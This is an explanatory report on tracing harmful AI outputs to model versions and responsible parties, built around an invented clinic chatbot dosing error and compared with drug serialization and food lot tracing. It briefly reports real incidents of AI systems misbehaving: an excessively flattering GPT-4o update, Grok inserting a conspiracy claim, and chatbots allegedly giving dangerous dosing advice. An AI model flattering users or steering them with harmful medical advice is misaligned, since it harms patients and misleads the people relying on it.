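# Tracing AI outputs and model versions back to accountable parties

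## What has to be linked to trace an AI output to someone responsible

Tracing an AI output means working back from something an AI system produced (an answer, an image, a purchase) to the service it came from, the software running at the time, and the people or companies responsible for it. Investigators do this after something has gone wrong, and they often have to start from outside the companies involved. Public databases have recorded more than 9,000 incidents of AI-related harm since 2016. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 of them with the US securities filings of the companies that provided or deployed the systems. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of these incidents in their filings.

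With some AI products, it is obvious whom to complain to. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) points out that OpenAI is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of its own chatbot. Most modern systems involve more organisations, according to Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) in *AI Supply Chains*. Their example is a healthcare app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. It relies on four organisations, not counting the owner of the computers: one trains the language model, a second adapts it, and two unrelated hospitals supply the data.

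### One wrong dose

Suppose a patient who has just started on methotrexate, an arthritis drug taken once a week, asks the chatbot on a small clinic's website how to take it. The reply gives the right number of tablets but the wrong frequency, once a day. The patient follows it for six days and ends up in hospital.

The clinic bought the chatbot from a software firm. The firm had downloaded a free language model, added its own instructions and code, and rented machines from a cloud company to run it. Someone identified only by a username had made the free model by training a large AI lab's model further on medical text, then posted it online.

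The case is invented but plausible. ECRI, a patient safety organisation, ranked misuse of AI chatbots first on its 2026 list of health technology hazards (*Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*). *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports similar findings from Doximity, which sells a rival dose-checking tool and so has an interest in the result.

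A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, plus some code for using them. Training sets the weights, and they govern how the model turns a question into an answer. If anyone can download, run and alter the weights, it is an open-weight model, and whatever people make from it by further training, merging or compressing is a derivative model. The answer also depends on things other than the weights. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Its maker, xAI, attributed this to a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions that go in ahead of every conversation (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*). For tracing purposes, a version therefore has to mean a fixed set of weights together with the settings, instructions and software that shape the outputs.

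The EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines a provider as a party that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, and the definition excludes people using AI privately. The software firm is therefore the provider of the chatbot, the clinic is the deployer, and the patient is a user. The Act does not define the host, the party whose computers run the model, but *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) separates those who make infrastructure available from those who use it, and notes that one organisation can be both. A deployer that trains a model further becomes a developer of the result, according to *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency.

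In the clinic's case the records would probably lie something like this:

| Party | Role | Records it is likely to hold | What it probably cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | User | The chat on screen, perhaps a screenshot | Anything behind the screen |
| Clinic | Deployer | Patient logins, its contract, its own chatbot settings | Which weights were running |
| Software firm | Provider of the chatbot | Code, instructions, release history, perhaps conversation logs | How the derivative's maker trained it |
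| Cloud company | Host | Customer account, billing, machine activity | What the machines were saying to patients, unless it logs content |
| Username | Provider of the derivative | Training data, name of the parent model | Who downloaded the file and why |
| AI lab | Provider of the original model | Original weights and training records | Everything that happened after release |

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) says that each actor can generally see only the parts it manages itself. Hopkins and colleagues add that the maker of a component typically knows its direct suppliers, sometimes their suppliers, and rarely the rest of the supply chain.

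### The five links

Tracing an output from the hospital bed to a responsible party takes five links: the output to a service, the service to a session and account, the session to a model version and configuration, the version to legal persons (people or organisations that can owe duties in law), and those legal persons to the one responsible.

To link the output to the service, somebody has to match what the patient saved against something the clinic's service recorded. The patient may have asked two or three chatbots that evening, and a screenshot is easy to crop or fake.

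The next step is to find the right conversation among the hundreds that day, and the login behind it. This is easy if there is a conversation ID. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI can find the matching logs when users attach the ID to a complaint. But the logs must still exist. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers contracts under which they would store no conversations unless the law required it. If the software firm also keeps its logs for 30 days, both sets of logs will be gone by the time a patient complains in the sixth week.

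Many organisations seem to fail at linking a session to a model version. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an invented case much like the clinic's, in which a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank needs to know which fine-tuned version was serving that channel at the time, which instruction templates and generation settings were active, who had approved them, and how its rollout switches were set. The switches matter because firms often release a new version to some users first, so two patients who ask the same question on the same evening can get answers from different versions. Ojewale and colleagues write that, in practice, these details are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

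Even if the firm finds the exact file, the weights contain no explicit record of who made them. Hopkins and colleagues compare a finished model to a blended soup because it is hard to tell from the result which models and datasets went into it. The investigator has to rely on the page the file came from, which gives a username and, if the uploader was truthful, the name of the lab's original model. If the account is no longer active and the website never checked who opened it, the investigator can trace the uploader no further than the username.

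A full list of names doesn't show who did what. Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models independently label the provider and deployer in a sample of incidents. The models' agreement was 0.86 to 0.92 for providers but only 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Human editors also have trouble assigning these roles. One public database lists the hackers who exploited a Meta system as its deployers, alongside Meta. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) calls this last link answerability and makes it depend on an unbroken human chain of responsibility.

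If any link is missing, the records beyond it can't be connected to the output. For example, if the software firm replaced the model file in March but kept the old file name, nobody can tell which file produced the reply, even though the firm has the conversation, the login and the clinic's contract, and the AI lab has perfect training records. The clinic and the firm can still be held responsible for offering the chatbot to patients. But nobody can rerun the question on the same model to check whether the fault lay in the weights or in the firm's instructions, and nobody can determine whether the maker of the derivative model was to blame.

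### Five words that people run together

Traceability, attribution, causation, accountability and liability often pass for one another. In the clinic's case each can be present while the next is missing.

Ojewale and colleagues define traceability as the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. It is a property of the records. *AI Sandbox* (2026), the technical report of a testing service that works under Finnish law, describes a host that can log each run with the user's identity, the time and the model version. The cloud company in the example might keep equally good logs but refuse to open them without a court order, in which case the output would be traceable even though nobody had traced it.

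Attribution is the finding that a particular service or account produced an output. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes the attribution of AI agents as linking harmful behaviour to the "responsible operator", but attribution establishes only who was running the agent, not whether they were responsible for the harm. Suppose the logs prove that the chatbot gave the mistaken daily dose, but the pharmacy had printed the same mistake on the box, and the patient followed the box and opened the chatbot only on the sixth day. The logs establish that the advice came from the chatbot, but that advice didn't cause the patient to start taking the wrong dose.

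Tracing causation also means explaining why the system produced the output. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company knew the version and had every record of it, but could only suggest that changes which had each looked beneficial "may have played a part" in combination. Reporting forms handle this uncertainty differently. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that reporters using the OECD's framework are asked whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, while those using the European Commission's template are at first asked only for a likely cause and give the root cause in a final report.

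Accountability requires someone who can be questioned. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) stresses the duty to explain one's conduct on request. Ojewale and colleagues add a body that can ask for the explanation and the possibility of consequences. If tests show that the extra medical training introduced the incorrect daily dose, but whoever did that training is known only by a username and can't be reached, no one can hold that person to account even though the cause of the error is known.

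Liability is the legal duty to pay or to bear a penalty. A health regulator could summon the software firm, get a full explanation and have the chatbot withdrawn, and the patient could still lose in court for having sued too late. Real cases often begin with a claim of liability. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) reports that a family is suing OpenAI over the death of a woman who, they say, cut her epilepsy medication on ChatGPT's advice. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* covers a second suit. Both complaints name the service from the start, but liability is still only an allegation.

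### Tracing back and tracing forward

Once the firm has traced the harm to a faulty version, it also has to find every other clinic and patient who got that version. Makers of food and medicines do both kinds of tracing, which is partly why they put lot codes or serial numbers on packages.

To trace back, investigators need a detailed record of one conversation. Tracing forward requires little about any single conversation, but the records must cover all of them and show which version served which clinic between which dates. A firm with detailed chat logs but no dated list of releases can trace back but not forward. The exact version connects the two, because it lets investigators notice that overdoses at three hospitals came from the same system, a use that Ezell and colleagues single out.

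The AI Act defines a recall as getting a system returned to its provider, taken out of service or disabled, and each of these assumes that the provider can find its deployers. After an accident in October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles, which was feasible because Cruise ran the fleet itself. The software firm could do the same with its clinics, but the person behind the username could not, because copies of the derivative are on machines whose owners never gave a name. A warning on the download page would reach only those who return to the page.

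### Accident, carelessness and concealment

How good the records have to be depends largely on how the parties behave. After an honest accident, everyone wants the output traced. The firm opens its logs and the clinic hands over its settings, so the records only need to be complete and agree on times and names. Someone also has to notice the harm, and automatic alarms miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents.

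A careless deployer can't supply the needed records, even if it wants to, because it never created them. Perhaps the clinic switched logging off to save money, or let six receptionists share one login. It helps to have a second set of records that someone else, for instance the software firm or the host, creates without any action by the clinic.

A party that hides is much harder to deal with, because it may delete or alter logs, or deny that the model was its own. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) describes similar behavior by carmakers, who met investigations by the US road safety regulator with denials and confusing answers. One of them later recalled its cars over the faults the regulator had identified. Against such a party, investigators need evidence from a source the party does not control, or in a form that shows tampering.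 If someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine, there is no outside host, so the investigator may have little beyond the output itself.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length code calculated from a file of any size. A common method, SHA-256, gives 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different code, and the US standards agency NIST describes finding two distinct inputs with the same code as "computationally infeasible". If the software firm records the hash of its model file on the day it goes live, an investigator can later compute the hash of the file in hand and check whether it is identical to the original. A hash can confirm an exact copy, but it can't show that one model derives from another, because a model with one altered weight has a hash as different from the original's as that of an unrelated model.

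A digital signature ties data to the holder of a key. The signer keeps a long secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines a document's hash with the private key to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the document. NIST's *digital signature* entry lists what this secures, which is the origin of the data, its integrity, and the signer's inability to disown it later. A signature does not keep the content secret. The clinic's investigators also need a trusted body to vouch for whose key it is. Even then, a signed log entry stating that a certain version answered at 21:40 proves only that the software firm made that statement, which may be false.

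## Medicines: a unique number on every package

Drug regulators have worked for years on a problem similar to the clinic's. A bottle of tablets passes through several companies that never open it, and a patient who falls ill may have only the bottle as evidence. Both the United States and the European Union now require serialization, which gives every package its own number. The older lot number covers a whole quantity of product made or packed together. Packages in the US and the EU carry similar numbers, but the two systems use them quite differently.

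### How the US law traces a package

The Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 covers most finished prescription drugs from manufacturer to pharmacy. Its text in the United States Code, *Pharmaceutical Distribution Supply Chain* (2014), requires a product identifier on the smallest unit that a manufacturer sells to a pharmacy. The identifier combines the drug's national product code, a serial number of up to 20 characters, the lot number and the expiry date. Manufacturers put it on the package both as a two-dimensional barcode and in human-readable print. The identifiers on two bottles of the same drug from the same lot differ only in the serial number.

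From 2015, whenever a package changed owner, the seller had to give the buyer the details of the sale (drug, quantity, lot, date, names and addresses), a history of all earlier sales back to the manufacturer, and a statement that the seller had not knowingly provided false information. The trade calls these records a pedigree. Companies keep the records for six years and may deal only with others that hold a valid licence or registration.

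The Act changed this design on 27 November 2023. Sale details must now be electronic and list the serial number of every package, but sellers no longer have to pass on the history of earlier sales. Each company need only keep records of its own purchases and sales, and must help gather the rest during an investigation. The investigator has to trace the bottle back one sale at a time, which Michael Rowe, a compliance consultant quoted in Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Trade & Channel Strategies 2025* (2025), calls a "rabbit hop of breadcrumb chasing". The investigator asks the pharmacy who sold it the bottle, then asks that wholesaler the same, and so on up to the manufacturer.

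Companies have to trace a medicine only when it is recalled or there is reason to think it may be counterfeit, stolen, diverted or otherwise unfit. A pharmacy with suspect stock sets it aside and checks the numbers on three packages or 10% of them, whichever is more. The manufacturer has 24 hours to say whether each number matches one it put on a package. If the product turns out to be illegitimate, the pharmacy has 24 hours to warn the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and any direct trading partner that may have received it. When regulators ask for sale records, manufacturers and wholesalers have 24 hours to answer, and pharmacies have two business days.

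The trail ends at the pharmacy counter, because the Act does not count dispensing to a patient as a transaction.

### How the EU cancels numbers

In the EU, manufacturers load each pack's serial number into a shared electronic register before the pack goes on sale. A pharmacist scans the pack when dispensing it. The system confirms that the number is active and then cancels it. Any later scan of the same number sets off an alarm. BASG (2023), the Austrian medicines regulator, reminded pharmacists that they must always make this check before handing over the diabetes drug Ozempic.

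A US check establishes whether the manufacturer ever issued the number. An EU check also establishes whether a pharmacy has already used it up.

### One number on 1,000 fakes

Suppose a counterfeiter buys one genuine pack, copies its number onto 1,000 fakes and sells them to pharmacies across a country. Now 1,001 packs have the same number. Assume pharmacies dispense them one after another, in random order.

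| Which packs pharmacists check | Fakes stopped | Fakes dispensed | First alarm, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, cancelling each number | 999 | 1 | 2nd pack |
| Those in half of pharmacies, cancelling each number | 499 | 501 | 4th pack |
| The 1 in 100 that look wrong, cancelling each number | 9 | 991 | 200th pack |
| The 1 in 100 that look wrong, asking only whether the manufacturer issued the number | 0 | 1,000 | None |

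Even if every pharmacy checks, one fake will almost certainly get through, because the number is still active when a pharmacy scans the first pack, and the odds are 1,000 to 1 that this pack is a fake. The genuine pack then sets off an alarm, as do the remaining fakes. If the counterfeiter had copied a number that a pharmacy had already cancelled when dispensing the genuine pack, pharmacists would stop all 1,000 fakes.

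If half of pharmacies check packs, the 500 fakes that go to the other half all reach patients, as does the first one scanned. But the system detects the copying long before most of the fakes are sold. It raises an alarm when the same number is scanned a second time. If pharmacists check a share p of packs, that happens on average at pack number 2/p, which here is the fourth pack. If the regulator then published the number, even pharmacies without scanners could look for it on their shelves.

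Assuming a random order is generous, because a counterfeiter who knows which pharmacies don't scan can sell all 1,000 packs there without triggering an alarm.

In the last row, ten pharmacists ask the manufacturer about the same number, and the manufacturer truthfully confirms it each time. Someone at the manufacturer might notice ten enquiries about one bottle, and the Act requires a manufacturer that suspects a fake to tell whoever asked. An investigator who compared sale records would also find that the same bottle had apparently gone to several buyers. The number check alone doesn't stop any of the packs, although a pharmacist may refuse one because of how it looks.

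### Fake Ozempic with genuine numbers

In October 2023, EMA, the EU's medicines agency, warned of injection pens falsely labelled as Ozempic, which was in short supply. The packs carried batch numbers, barcodes and serial numbers from genuine packs, but the serial numbers showed as inactive when scanned. The German regulator published one serial number for each of two batches, Securing Industry reported. GMP-Compliance's *Ozempic Falsifications* notes that both batches were real, so most of the boxes in them were fine. A warning by batch number alone would have covered good medicine as well as the fakes. Laboratory tests found insulin in the pens instead of Ozempic's active ingredient, according to *Gefälschtes Ozempic*, a report on PTA in Love, a German site for pharmacy staff.

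The fakes had already got past several wholesalers. The Independent reported that they went from an Austrian wholesaler to Germany and then to two wholesalers in Britain. The German and Austrian authorities faulted the wholesalers in their countries for not following required procedures, including security measures. The British regulator told Euronews (2023) that all the affected pens had been accounted for and none had gone to UK patients. The organisation that runs the EU system confirmed that no fakes had emerged in retail pharmacies. PTA in Love's *Ozempic-Fälschung* reported that, months later, the German regulator had found no more packs with the first batch's copied number and no fakes with other numbers.

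This is fairly good evidence for checking every pack at the counter, though the register was not the only defence. DocCheck, a German medical site, noted that the fake pen had a blue release button where the real one's was grey, so an attentive pharmacist could have spotted it. The register also doesn't protect people who buy outside pharmacies. Several people in Austria went to hospital with seizures or low blood sugar after using suspected fakes, which they presumably bought elsewhere, since none had surfaced in pharmacies.

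Batch numbers give much weaker protection than unique package numbers. Thousands of genuine boxes can share a batch number, so seeing the same one twice doesn't suggest a fake. In *How fake Ozempic batch numbers help criminal groups spread dangerous drugs*, Patrick Wingrove of Reuters reported that fakes with a single batch number meant for Egypt had appeared in at least ten countries.

### Forged papers for HIV medicines

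The worst US failure involved the paperwork for Biktarvy and Descovy, two Gilead Sciences drugs that treat or prevent HIV. Gilead accused a network of 140 companies and people of selling pharmacies 85,247 counterfeit bottles worth more than $250 million, according to *Fake HIV medication has made its way to U.S. pharmacies—and patients* (2021), a running account by Partnership for Safe Medicines, which campaigns against counterfeit drugs. Suppliers bought many of the bottles from homeless or addicted HIV patients, a Gilead spokesperson said in Axios' *Gilead says ring of drug suppliers sold counterfeit HIV medication* (2022). Some of the bottles had been refilled with other drugs and resealed. In a sworn statement, *Declaration of Susmitha Sunkara* (2021), a Gilead quality director described a patient who took an antipsychotic from a sealed Biktarvy bottle and then could not speak or walk.

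The bottles came with pedigrees. One, for five bottles of Biktarvy, appears in *Safe Chain Response to Gilead Letter of Nov 23* (Rumore and Colosi, 2020), an exchange between lawyers for Gilead and the distributor Safe Chain Solutions. According to the pedigree, Gilead sold the bottles to a drug cooperative in September 2018, a pharmacy in New York bought them that October, a firm called Boulevard 9229 bought them almost two years later, and Safe Chain bought them on 28 September 2020. The pedigree includes the standard statement that the seller "did not knowingly provide false transaction information". Safe Chain asked Gilead to confirm the first sale, and four days later Gilead replied that the details did not match its records.

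Many of the forgeries were crude enough for any pharmacist to catch in a minute. Gilead sold its HIV drugs to only sixteen US distributors and listed them on its website, but many pedigrees named another company as the first buyer (Gilead Sciences' *Second Amended Complaint* (2021)). Detecting others required Gilead's own records. Sunkara found one pedigree that dated the first sale to August 2019, though Gilead made the lot in December 2019, and another that dated it to January 2021, though the lot had sold out in August 2020. She could catch both because the pedigrees gave the lot number and the date of the first sale. The Act let wholesalers omit both details if they had bought directly from the manufacturer.

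The pedigrees were partly true. Several named Boulevard 9229 or another firm, Gentek, as Safe Chain's supplier, and prosecutors later proved that Safe Chain had bought more than $35 million of black-market drugs from Boulevard 9229 and more than $42 million from Gentek. The invented entries were for earlier sales, for which Safe Chain's customers had no records of their own to compare. This supports the 2023 design. When the whole history travelled with the bottle, one forger could write every company's entries. An investigator now asks each company for its own part of the history, though a company can still lie about that part.

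A company can also refuse to say where it got a medicine. After a pharmacy reported a Biktarvy bottle with the wrong tablets in it, Gilead asked Safe Chain for the pedigree at least five times between August 2020 and February 2021, according to the complaint. Safe Chain replied only that it had bought the bottle from an "authorized trading partner". The Act set a deadline for giving such records to regulators but none for giving them to a manufacturer in Gilead's position, and it required wholesalers to keep them confidential from almost everyone except officials and their own buyers. Since November 2023, companies have had to be able to help a licensed trading partner investigate a suspect product.

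In October 2025 a jury convicted two of Safe Chain's three owners, the brothers Patrick and Charles Boyd, over more than $92 million of HIV drugs. The third had already pleaded guilty. Pharmacies had reported bottles with the wrong medicine at least a dozen times, and the company's own compliance director had repeatedly warned the brothers about their suppliers, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Florida (*Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Convicted*). The brothers received 38 years in prison between them (HHS OIG, *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Sentenced*, 2026), and Partnership for Safe Medicines lists the case as under appeal. The investigation that led to these convictions started because patients found the wrong tablets, even though the law already required a pedigree for every sale.

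A register like the EU's would probably have caught the second-hand bottles much sooner, provided each bottle still carried its number and the next pharmacy scanned it. A pharmacy had already dispensed the bottles, so their numbers would have been cancelled.

### When the data do not match the goods

Honest companies also produce records that don't match their packages. In August 2024 Dave Mason, who led serialization at the drugmaker Novartis, told FDA officials that 25–30% of the industry was not ready and was not sending serialized data to its trading partners. He also had "grave concerns" about the quality of the data that did arrive. *FDA officials resist calls to further delay DSCSA enforcement* (Eglovitch, 2024) reports the exchange and a distributor's warning that missing data would cause shortages. A wholesaler that receives genuine medicine without a matching file must either delay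 the medicine or ignore the mismatch.

By the following summer most manufacturers had their systems running, but Eglovitch (2025), in *Manufacturers largely met May DSCSA deadline without major issues, experts say*, still found badly printed barcodes, wrong codes and scanners that wholesalers had set up incorrectly. Errors can also arise because the Act lets companies infer what is in a sealed case from the code on the outside. If a packer puts one wrong bottle in the case, every company that relies on that code will record a bottle it doesn't have.

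Errors of this kind cause false alarms, and a system that scans every pack, as the EU's does, is especially prone to them. A genuine pack can set off an alarm because the manufacturer never uploaded its number or because a pharmacist scanned it twice. Suppose a country dispenses a million packs a day, ten of them are fake, and one genuine pack in 1,000 fails its scan. Pharmacists then get about 1,000 false alarms for every ten real ones. After a few weeks, many will probably assume that the next alarm is false too. The error rate would have to fall to one in 100,000 for false alarms to be as rare as real ones.

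The FDA is running out of 10-digit product codes and plans to move to 12 digits. Rowe expects the change to take five or six years and to require new barcodes, as well as new databases that can still read the old ones.

### Fourteen years of deadlines

Congress gave the industry ten years to reach package-level tracing. The actual timetable has been longer.

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 27 November 2013 | The Act becomes law |
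| 27 November 2023 | Package-level electronic tracing falls due for everyone; the FDA allows another year |
| 27 November 2024 | The extra year ends; phased exemptions begin |
| 27 May 2025 | Exemption ends for manufacturers and repackagers |
| 27 August 2025 | Exemption ends for wholesalers |
| 27 November 2025 | Exemption ends for larger pharmacies |
| 27 November 2027 | Exemption ends for small pharmacies, after an earlier date of November 2026 |

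At the August 2024 meeting, FDA officials insisted they would keep to the November deadline. About six weeks later, they announced the phased exemptions. NABP, the association of US pharmacy boards, noted that a company qualified only if it had completed data connections with its immediate trading partners or could document efforts to do so. An exempt company still had to deal only with licensed partners and investigate suspect products.

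The phased approach seems to have worked better than a single date. Manufacturers went first, and experts who spoke to Eglovitch knew of only two or three that had needed individual exceptions. The extra eighteen months, rather than the phasing, may partly explain this. But the order made some sense, because wholesalers can't receive good data until manufacturers send it.

Small pharmacies are a harder case. The FDA counts a pharmacy as small if the company that owns it has 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians. In April 2026 their trade association, NCPA, was still preparing them for a November deadline (*Navigating the 2026 DSCSA deadline*, 2026). In August the FDA gave them another year. They lack the money and systems to exchange package-level data, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *FDA Launches Small Dispenser Assessment, Grants DSCSA Exemptions* (2026). The Act had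 called for a study by May 2022 of whether they could exchange this data, but the FDA was still asking them to fill in the survey more than four years later.

### One weak company in the chain

The exemption covers the small pharmacies' trading partners too, where they need it. A wholesaler may therefore send a small pharmacy records that list only lots. If a manufacturer then has to find a package by its serial number, it can trace the package only as far as the wholesaler, and the practical remedy is to warn every small pharmacy that received anything from the lot. An investigator can't find out in advance where this will happen because, according to FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*, companies that use the exemption don't have to tell the agency.

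A gap in the middle of the chain is worse. Each company's records identify only the company before it, so if a wholesaler has lost its purchase records, the investigator doesn't know whom to ask next. Suppose four companies handle a bottle and each can produce the right record 95% of the time. If their failures are independent, the whole trace succeeds in 81% of cases (0.95⁴). If one company's rate drops to 50%, the figure falls to 43%. Improving the other three companies' records would help little, because even if they were perfect the trace would succeed only half the time.

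### What carries over to AI

The clinic in the methotrexate case relies on its software firm to say which model is running, just as pharmacies relied on Safe Chain to say where its bottles came from. The Gilead case suggests checking such claims against a record that another party holds. For a claim about an unaltered model, that party could be the AI lab that made the model.

AI is easier to trace than medicine in one respect, because a model file's hash changes with its contents. A medicine's serial number identifies only the package, so a genuine bottle could hold the wrong tablets. But identical copies of a model share a hash, just as packages from the same batch share a lot number. If a thousand people download the same open-weight model, the hash can't show which copy gave the patient the wrong dose.

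Cancelling numbers wouldn't work for AI outputs. It works for medicines because a physical package can be in only one place, so a number that turns up twice means someone has made a copy or a mistake. If the patient forwards the chatbot's answer to ten relatives, there are eleven copies, all genuine. Any mark on the answer would be copied too, unless somebody removed it.

It makes more sense to number the event in which the service produced the answer, as a conversation ID does. Someone could still attach a real ID to an altered screenshot, much as the counterfeiters put real numbers on fake Ozempic, but here the firm can compare the screenshot with the text in its log, if it still has the log. US drug companies have to keep their records for six years, while the clinic's software firm may keep its own for 30 days.

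## Food: tracing a contaminated product through its lots

Unlike a sealed bottle of tablets, which reaches the pharmacy as it left the factory, lettuce changes on its way to the customer. A farm cuts it, a processing plant washes and shreds it with lettuce from other farms, and a restaurant puts a handful into a taco. By the time someone falls ill, the food and its packaging are usually gone. The food industry therefore tracks lots rather than single packages, and Congress has forbidden the FDA to require tracking of even individual cases of food.

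### One step back, one step forward

A 2002 US law led the FDA to require food companies to record where each product came from and where it went next, a rule known as "one step back, one step forward". Farms and restaurants were exempt, according to *The Food and Drug Administration's Food Traceability Rule* (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Companies that made, processed or packed food also had to record a lot number if one existed, but distributors and shops didn't have to.

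No company knows the product's whole route, so investigators have to ask one company at a time, as they do with medicines. In a Congressional Research Service example, patients bought food from two restaurants and a grocery store whose supply chains included 15 other companies. One restaurant names two distributors. The first bought directly from a grower. The second bought from a repacker, the repacker from a packer, and the packer from a different grower. Each company has up to 24 hours to produce its records, so a chain of five companies can take five days to trace even if all of them meet the deadline.

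Investigators do this for all three outlets and look for a common supplier. In the example, only one grower supplied all three, which makes it the likely source. The method is much less informative about a supplier that sells to nearly everyone, because it would appear on every list whether or not its food was contaminated.

### An attempt to trace 40 groceries

The US health department's inspector general tested how well this worked by trying to trace 40 food products back to the farm or the US border (*Traceability in the Food Supply Chain*, HHS Office of Inspector General, 2009). Staff bought ten kinds of food, including eggs, flour, tomatoes and bagged salad, in each of four metropolitan areas, then contacted 220 facilities to trace them. They counted a product as traced only if every company could match its records to that item or its lot and no more than ten farms had contributed to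 the lot.

| Result | Products | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Traced all the way | 5 | Three cartons of eggs, a yogurt and a bottle of water |
| Likely companies identified | 31 | Most companies could only estimate which deliveries might have included the item |
| Likely companies not identified | 4 | At least one company gave no information about its sources |

Most of the successful traces were easy. Each of the three cartons of eggs had gone straight from a farm to a shop. The yogurt was harder to trace because it involved four facilities and four farms.

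The inspectors also found that 70 of the 118 companies covered by the rule (59%) could not supply all the required contact details. A missing phone number counted as a failure, and only six companies supplied nothing, so these gaps hindered tracing less than the lack of lot numbers did. None of the 21 retailers that the inspectors interviewed kept lot numbers, and neither did 30 of the 44 distributors, wholesalers and warehouses, though the law did not require most of these companies to do so.

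Better record-keeping could only partly solve the problem of mixing food from different farms. Of 37 facilities that bought directly from farms, 15 combined food from more than ten farms, and almost half of these combined food from 100 or more. To trace one bag of flour, a storage company had to list every farm that had delivered wheat in the previous harvest season. The manager of a grain store estimated that contaminated grain from a single farm could put millions of bags at risk.

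The Office of Inspector General acknowledged that forty products are too few to represent the food supply. But the test probably gives a fair idea of why traces failed, since the same gaps recurred across cities and foods.

### A code that travels with the food

In 2011 Congress ordered the FDA to require better records for high-risk foods. The agency missed its deadlines, two advocacy groups sued, and a settlement led to the Food Traceability Rule of November 2022. The rule covers listed foods, including leafy greens, cucumbers, tomatoes, sprouts, many cheeses, eggs, nut butters and fish.

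The rule requires companies to keep records of seven "critical tracking events": harvesting, cooling, first packing, landing from a fishing boat, shipping, receiving and transformation. The required details, called key data elements, vary by event and include dates, locations and suppliers.

The most important detail is the traceability lot code. Whoever first packs a vegetable, or first receives a fish on land, assigns the code. The FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* requires warehouses and distributors to pass it on without replacing it. Only a company that transforms the food assigns a new code, which it must be able to link to the old ones. Transformation includes cooking, cutting, mixing two lots, repacking and relabeling.

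During an outbreak, a company has 24 hours to send the FDA a sortable spreadsheet of its tracing records, unless the agency agrees to more time. The old rule had the same deadline, but investigators need to make fewer requests under the new one. A restaurant's records should include the packer's lot code and show who assigned it, so investigators can skip the distributors in between. If nobody has transformed the food, tracing it through a chain of five companies takes two requests instead of five. Each transformation adds another request, because the company that changed the code has to look up which lots it used.

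Restaurants and shops with food sales of up to $250,000 a year are exempt. The FDA estimated that this leaves out 19% of retail food businesses but only about 1% of their sales.

### Eight farms and one wash line

Suppose a plant receives one lot of lettuce from each of eight farms on the same day. It washes and shreds the lots one at a time, changes the water after each, and packs each lot into 1,000 cases. It gives each packed lot a new code and records which farm's code it replaced. The fifth farm's lettuce carries a parasite, and people fall ill at a restaurant that received lettuce only from that lot. Because the code identifies the farm, the plant recalls only those 1,000 cases and inspectors visit only that farm.

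Now suppose the distributor left the run code off the delivery note. The restaurant knows which plant shredded its lettuce and on what day, but the box could have come from any of the eight runs. The plant has to recall 8,000 cases and inspectors have to visit eight farms, even though the plant's own records are perfect.

| What the companies do | Cases to recall | Farms that could be the source |
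|---|---|---|
| Separate runs, fresh water, every code kept | 1,000 | 1 |
| Separate runs, reused water, every code kept | 8,000 | 5 |
| Separate runs, fresh water, run code missing from the delivery note | 8,000 | 8 |
| All eight lots washed together, every code kept | 8,000 | 8 |

In the second row, the parasite in run 5 could have come from that run's lot or from any of the four before it. If it came from the first lot, it could be in all eight runs. In the last row, one new code correctly points to all eight farms, but nobody can tell which one was responsible. In both cases the lots have physically mixed, and keeping every code can't separate them again.

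The farms probably have other customers too. If each farm sent the plant a tenth of its harvest, 10,000 cases' worth of lettuce is suspect when one farm is, and 80,000 when eight are.

Investigators can sometimes identify the contaminated run even when a code is missing. Say a second restaurant with sick customers received runs 2 and 5, and a third received runs 5 and 8. Run 5 is the likely source, because it is the only run those two share and the first restaurant could have received it too. But this works only after people have fallen ill at more than one restaurant, and the plant has to decide before then what to recall.

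### Two trials of better tracing

The FDA commissioned the Institute of Food Technologists, a professional society, to run two pilot projects in 2011 and 2012. One traced whole and sliced tomatoes, and the other traced chicken, peanuts and crushed red pepper through four processed foods. Each was a mock investigation that worked back from several points of sale to look for a common source. Representatives of more than 100 organisations took part.

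Many of the systems companies already used could do some tracing, but companies communicated poorly with each other, used different terms and had no standard set of records. The FDA concluded that one-step records were not always enough to connect shops and restaurants to a common supplier. It recommended that everyone record the same set of details, which is roughly what the later rule required.

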